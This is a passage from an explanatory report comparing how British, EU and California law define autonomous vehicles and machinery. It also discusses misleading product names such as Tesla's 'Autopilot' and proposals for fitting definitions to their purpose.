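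UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, is narrower. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system drives, but a driver must be available to take over, and the car must stop itself if the driver does not respond when prompted.

### One delivery van under three laws

Suppose a company runs a delivery van with no driver's seat, and a remote operator can watch through its cameras and apply its brakes. Whether the van counts as autonomous depends on what the operator does and which law applies.

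The Machinery Regulation would not cover this van, because it excludes motor vehicles that fall under EU vehicle-approval law. It could cover a similar machine built only to carry parcels around a private depot. UN Regulation No. 157 would not apply to the van either, since the van has no driver to take over. The table uses the depot version for the EU column, and its verdicts are inferences from the wording of the laws, which no court has yet applied to such a case.

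| What the operator does | Britain: is the van travelling autonomously? | EU: is the depot version autonomous mobile machinery? | California: is it an autonomous vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches constantly and brakes for hazards that the van misses | No | No | Only if its maker is developing it to manage alone |
| Watches constantly, ready to brake, although the van can handle hazards alone | No | Probably | Yes |
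| Responds only when the van sends an alert | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three laws differ on the middle row. In Britain, the journey is not autonomous because the operator is ready to intervene. In California, the van is an autonomous vehicle because it could drive without the operator. The EU definition depends on whether the safety functions need an operator, and here they do not.

The company may still have duties despite the British verdict. Authorisation depends on whether the van is capable of travelling autonomously, so the van could keep its authorisation while somebody watched it. The operator's licence covers any journey with the authorised driverless feature switched on, including this one.

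The top row is uncertain in California because the rules have changed. The California DMV's earlier regulations, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), described a test vehicle as one that needed continuous supervision by a test driver or a remote operator. Under the current version, a person monitoring from inside a test vehicle does not affect its classification, but there is no matching provision for a person monitoring from an office. The van may still qualify, because the definition extends to vehicles "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. A bill from the 2019–2020 session, reproduced by LegiPlex (2019), would have made the position clearer by excluding only driver-assistance systems that need monitoring by somebody in the driver's seat. Dependence on a remote operator would then not have counted against the van, but the current Vehicle Code does not include that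 wording.

Remote supervision thus has almost opposite roles in these laws. A British journey is not autonomous if a person watches it closely enough, whereas EU rules may forbid an autonomous machine in a depot to move unless its supervisory function is active. The two rules are compatible because the EU supervisor receives alerts and is not expected to watch all the time. But if a manufacturer wrote only "remotely supervised" in its safety case, British assessors could not tell how closely the person watches, and EU assessors could not tell whether the machine can move while the supervisory function is inactive.

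### Safety inside the definition of autonomy

The EU defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery whose essential safety functions are ensured without an operator's permanent interaction. In its glossary, bidt objects to this definition, pointing out that a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions failed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe.

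Suppose dust covers the sensor that a depot robot uses to detect people, and the robot keeps moving with nobody controlling it. On a literal reading, it is no longer autonomous mobile machinery, so the rules for such machinery stop applying when the robot has become more dangerous and they are most needed.

Lawmakers probably did not intend the literal reading. The Regulation mainly governs how manufacturers design and build machines before selling them. It therefore makes more sense to classify a robot by what the manufacturer intends its autonomous mode to do, as SAE levels do for vehicles. On that reading, a blocked sensor would be a fault in an autonomous machine. The Regulation also requires the control system of every machine, autonomous or not, to be designed so that faults do not lead to hazardous situations.

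Even so, bidt has identified a real drafting problem. A manufacturer whose robot was never able to detect people reliably could argue that the robot's essential safety functions were never ensured, and that it therefore never needed a supervisory function. A regulator could rightly reply that the general safety requirements still apply, but better wording would have prevented the argument. The definition could have covered any mobile machine designed to travel and work without an operator's permanent interaction, and a separate clause could have required its safety functions to work in that mode.

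The British Act treats autonomy and safety as separate requirements, and the government has to be satisfied that a vehicle meets both before authorising it. A car that drove itself through red lights with nobody monitoring it would be autonomous under the Act but would fail the test for authorisation.

### Self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation has its own term, "self-evolving behaviour", for how machines change themselves. It is close to adaptiveness, and the European Union treats it separately from autonomy. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" are on a list of high-risk products that also includes vehicle-servicing lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Their manufacturers must involve an independent assessment body rather than simply declare that they comply.

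The Regulation also restricts what such a machine may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. If the machine is also designed to operate with some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data on safety-related decisions, which authorities can check for a year.

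For example, a depot robot might learn which aisles are busy in the morning and choose quieter routes. If it also learned to pass closer to people because nobody had complained, it would break the rule. The manufacturer could comply by fixing the minimum distance in conventional software that the learning system cannot alter, like the separate dose limit in an insulin pump.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the list covers frozen models. A frozen pedestrian detector does not evolve in use, so it is not on the list if the words have their ordinary meaning, which seems the better reading. A broader reading might include it because its behaviour evolved during training. Under the ordinary reading, the manufacturer of a frozen detector might avoid the independent assessment needed for one that learns in use, even though a frozen detector that misses people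 in dark coats can be as dangerous.

Part of this gap may close later. The EU originally meant AI safety components in machinery to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, whose definition of AI does not require adaptiveness. On 27 July 2026, an amending law made the Machinery Regulation the main technical framework for these components, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. Most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions therefore no longer apply to them directly, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

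Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change worrying, because AI increasingly performs functions that protect workers from injury or death. Manufacturers fairly complained about having to satisfy two sets of rules for one component. But the Machinery Regulation may apply without the new AI requirements for about a year and a half after January 2027. During that time, the meaning of "self-evolving" will probably matter more than its drafters expected.

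### What names do to beliefs

Few drivers will read these definitions. They are more likely to judge a system by its name, and a Level 2 system is safe only if drivers understand that they must watch the road.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Driving Assistant Plus, ProPILOT Assist, Super Cruise and Traffic Jam Assist. Respondents learned a system's name, but not its maker or what it did, and judged whether various activities would be safe while using it. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with about 3% for the other systems.

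The survey is good evidence that people expect more from "Autopilot" than from the other names, but weaker evidence that the word itself is the reason. Tesla's product was already famous, and some respondents may have remembered news reports or videos of drivers with their hands in their laps.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided that problem in a 2020 experiment by inventing two names for the same Level 2 system. One group learned about "AutonoDrive" through an introduction that stressed what the system could do, and the other learned about "DriveAssist" through one that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Afterwards, the first group expected more of the system, but because the name and the introduction changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference was due to the name.

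Experience with a system can also outweigh its name. In a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, published by the IIHS in 2022, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. People who knew only the names had thought "Super Cruise" suggested less automation than "Autopilot". But Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, and this experience probably influenced its users more than the name did. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

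None of these studies measured crashes. For a name to cause a crash, a driver has to believe it, look away because of it, and still be looking away when the system makes a mistake. Any attention monitor must also fail to bring the driver's attention back in time. Each step is plausible, but a good monitor could make a misleading name fairly harmless, and even an accurate name might not be enough to prevent crashes if the monitor is poor.

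Comparing crash rates between brands would not show whether a name affects safety, because cars with different names also have different sensors, software, buyers and attention monitors. A more convincing study would compare drivers of the same car before and after its name changed. For now, an assessor has reason to treat a misleading name as a hazard, but no basis for estimating how many crashes it causes.

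### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sold its driver-assistance features in California as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021, its marketing also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, alleging that the names and the description were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, according to an SCVNews report based on the department's account. The DMV thus used the legal definition of an autonomous vehicle to judge advertising for cars that did not meet it.

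An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings, but it put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot". By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the word to market its cars in the state, and the DMV did not suspend either licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

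Tesla argued that it had always told drivers to stay attentive, that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected the names. After the decision, the company also said no customer had come forward with a complaint.

The complaint about the DMV's long silence is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but it has no bearing on whether drivers misunderstood the names. The free-speech argument is weaker, since American law gives little protection to misleading advertising. Warnings do help, but they have to correct an impression the name has already given. The lack of complaints proves little, because drivers who overestimate a system have no reason to complain until it fails. However, the DMV had to show only that the marketing was misleading, so its decision is not evidence that the names caused crashes.

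Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe while seeking approval for the system. Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version in April 2026 and stated that a car with it "is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany's transport ministry objected that the name was misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Tesla offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and by early October it was using that name on its European websites. In the United States, it still sells the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

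Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that little else on the German sales page had changed. Tesla still promised that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, claimed that the system was seven times safer than human drivers, and ended the page with a section headed "The future is autonomous". The new name is a clear improvement, because buyers can see from it that the driver is still driving. But a buyer who reads the whole page may still think that the car drives itself.

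The change will not clearly show whether names affect crashes, because any drop in crashes might instead be due to lower speeds. Tesla and the German ministry also agreed that the system may exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, whereas the version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows up to 50%.

### Banning, reserving and explaining words

One remedy is to ban the troublesome words. SAE International's committee tried this for "autonomous" in its own standard, but it has no power over advertisers. Even if the law banned particular words, marketing departments could find others that suggest the same thing. California's Vehicle Code has therefore also barred manufacturers and dealers, since 2023, from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in any way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car was autonomous. Such a rule is harder to evade than a list of banned words,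 but somebody has to judge each case, and the DMV took more than two years to reach a decision after making its accusations against Tesla.

A second remedy is to reserve certain words for products that meet a legal standard. Under the British Act, ministers will be able to restrict specified terms to authorised automated vehicles, and a separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. If the government suspends a vehicle's authorisation, the vehicle no longer counts as authorised for these purposes. Buyers could then infer from a restricted term that a vehicle is authorised to drive itself, but not where it may do so. A car authorised only for motorways could still mislead a buyer who mostly drives on other roads.

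Manufacturers could also describe what a feature does and what the person must do. A description of a Level 2 feature might read: "This system steers and controls your speed on main roads. You must watch the road at all times, and brake if the system does not." In his blog, Safe Autonomy, Koopman similarly suggests that the SAE levels are arguably the wrong way to describe automation to anyone except the engineers who design it. The same approach works for other machines. An insulin pump's label could explain that the pump chooses and delivers doses but the wearer must check the tube when an alarm sounds.

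The two-sentence description is the most useful remedy for safety assurance because an assessor can test the claim in each sentence. For example, the assessor could ask owners a week after purchase who has to brake for a stationary lorry, and count the wrong answers. The description is too long to be a brand name, so manufacturers would still need a short name that does not contradict it.

### One definition or several

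The last remedy is to accept that there will be several definitions and fit each one to its purpose. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) proposes this for autonomous weapons, which still lack a broadly agreed definition after more than a decade of discussion at the United Nations. Lundgren and Wood would start from a simple base definition and add components as a particular system or rule requires. They believe the method could be adapted to other technologies.

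Lundgren and Wood want a base definition to be accurate, useful, and acceptable to specialists and non-specialists. They also want it to be neutral in three ways, and these neutrality requirements are a good test for definitions outside the military.

- It should not prejudge later debates. If "autonomous" meant "able to learn in use", for example, autonomous weapons would be almost impossible to test adequately, simply because of how people had defined them. The EU machinery definition has a similar fault, because it makes safety a condition of being autonomous.
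- It should not be designed to ensure that the things it defines do or do not exist yet. The ISO/IEC definition of autonomy as self-government fails this test in effect, though probably not by design.
- It should not tie a broad technology to one use. A definition of autonomy that mentioned steering would suit cars and exclude insulin pumps.

Lundgren and Wood's main example of a definition with a political purpose comes from Britain's Ministry of Defence. In 2017 the ministry defined autonomous systems as ones that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", and then stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons. That may have been true under its definition, but most people in the debate use a much broader one, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human input. Lundgren and Wood note that the broader definition is also problematic,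 because it includes even landmines.

The example also shows the main risk of letting each document define its own terms, which is that the writer can choose a definition to suit a conclusion. A robot manufacturer could define "autonomous" narrowly enough for its product to escape a duty, or broadly enough to make the product sound advanced. A modular definition does not prevent this, but it makes the choice easier to notice because readers can see which component the writer added or left out. The regulator should therefore define the word when a duty depends on it.

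A single definition for all purposes is unlikely and unnecessary. British lawmakers needed to identify who is responsible for a vehicle when no human is driving, EU lawmakers needed design rules for machines that work near people, and California needed to decide which vehicles require a permit. A definition broad enough for all three would probably be too vague for any of them. Each law or safety case can state its own definition, as long as it also specifies which decisions the machine makes and what people must do.

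Product names are different because buyers see the name without the definition. The few words that suggest a person can stop paying attention, such as "self-driving", need a single public meaning, and restricting their use by law is a reasonable way to establish it.

Separate definitions also become dangerous when evidence gathered under one is presented under another. Suppose the delivery company drives its van a million miles in California while operators watch constantly, ready to brake, and then presents the record in Britain as a million autonomous miles. That description would be natural in California, where the van is an autonomous vehicle, but none of those miles were autonomous by the British definition. The record might show that the van and its operators are safe together, but the British authorities would need to know how often the operators braked and what would have happened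 if they had not.
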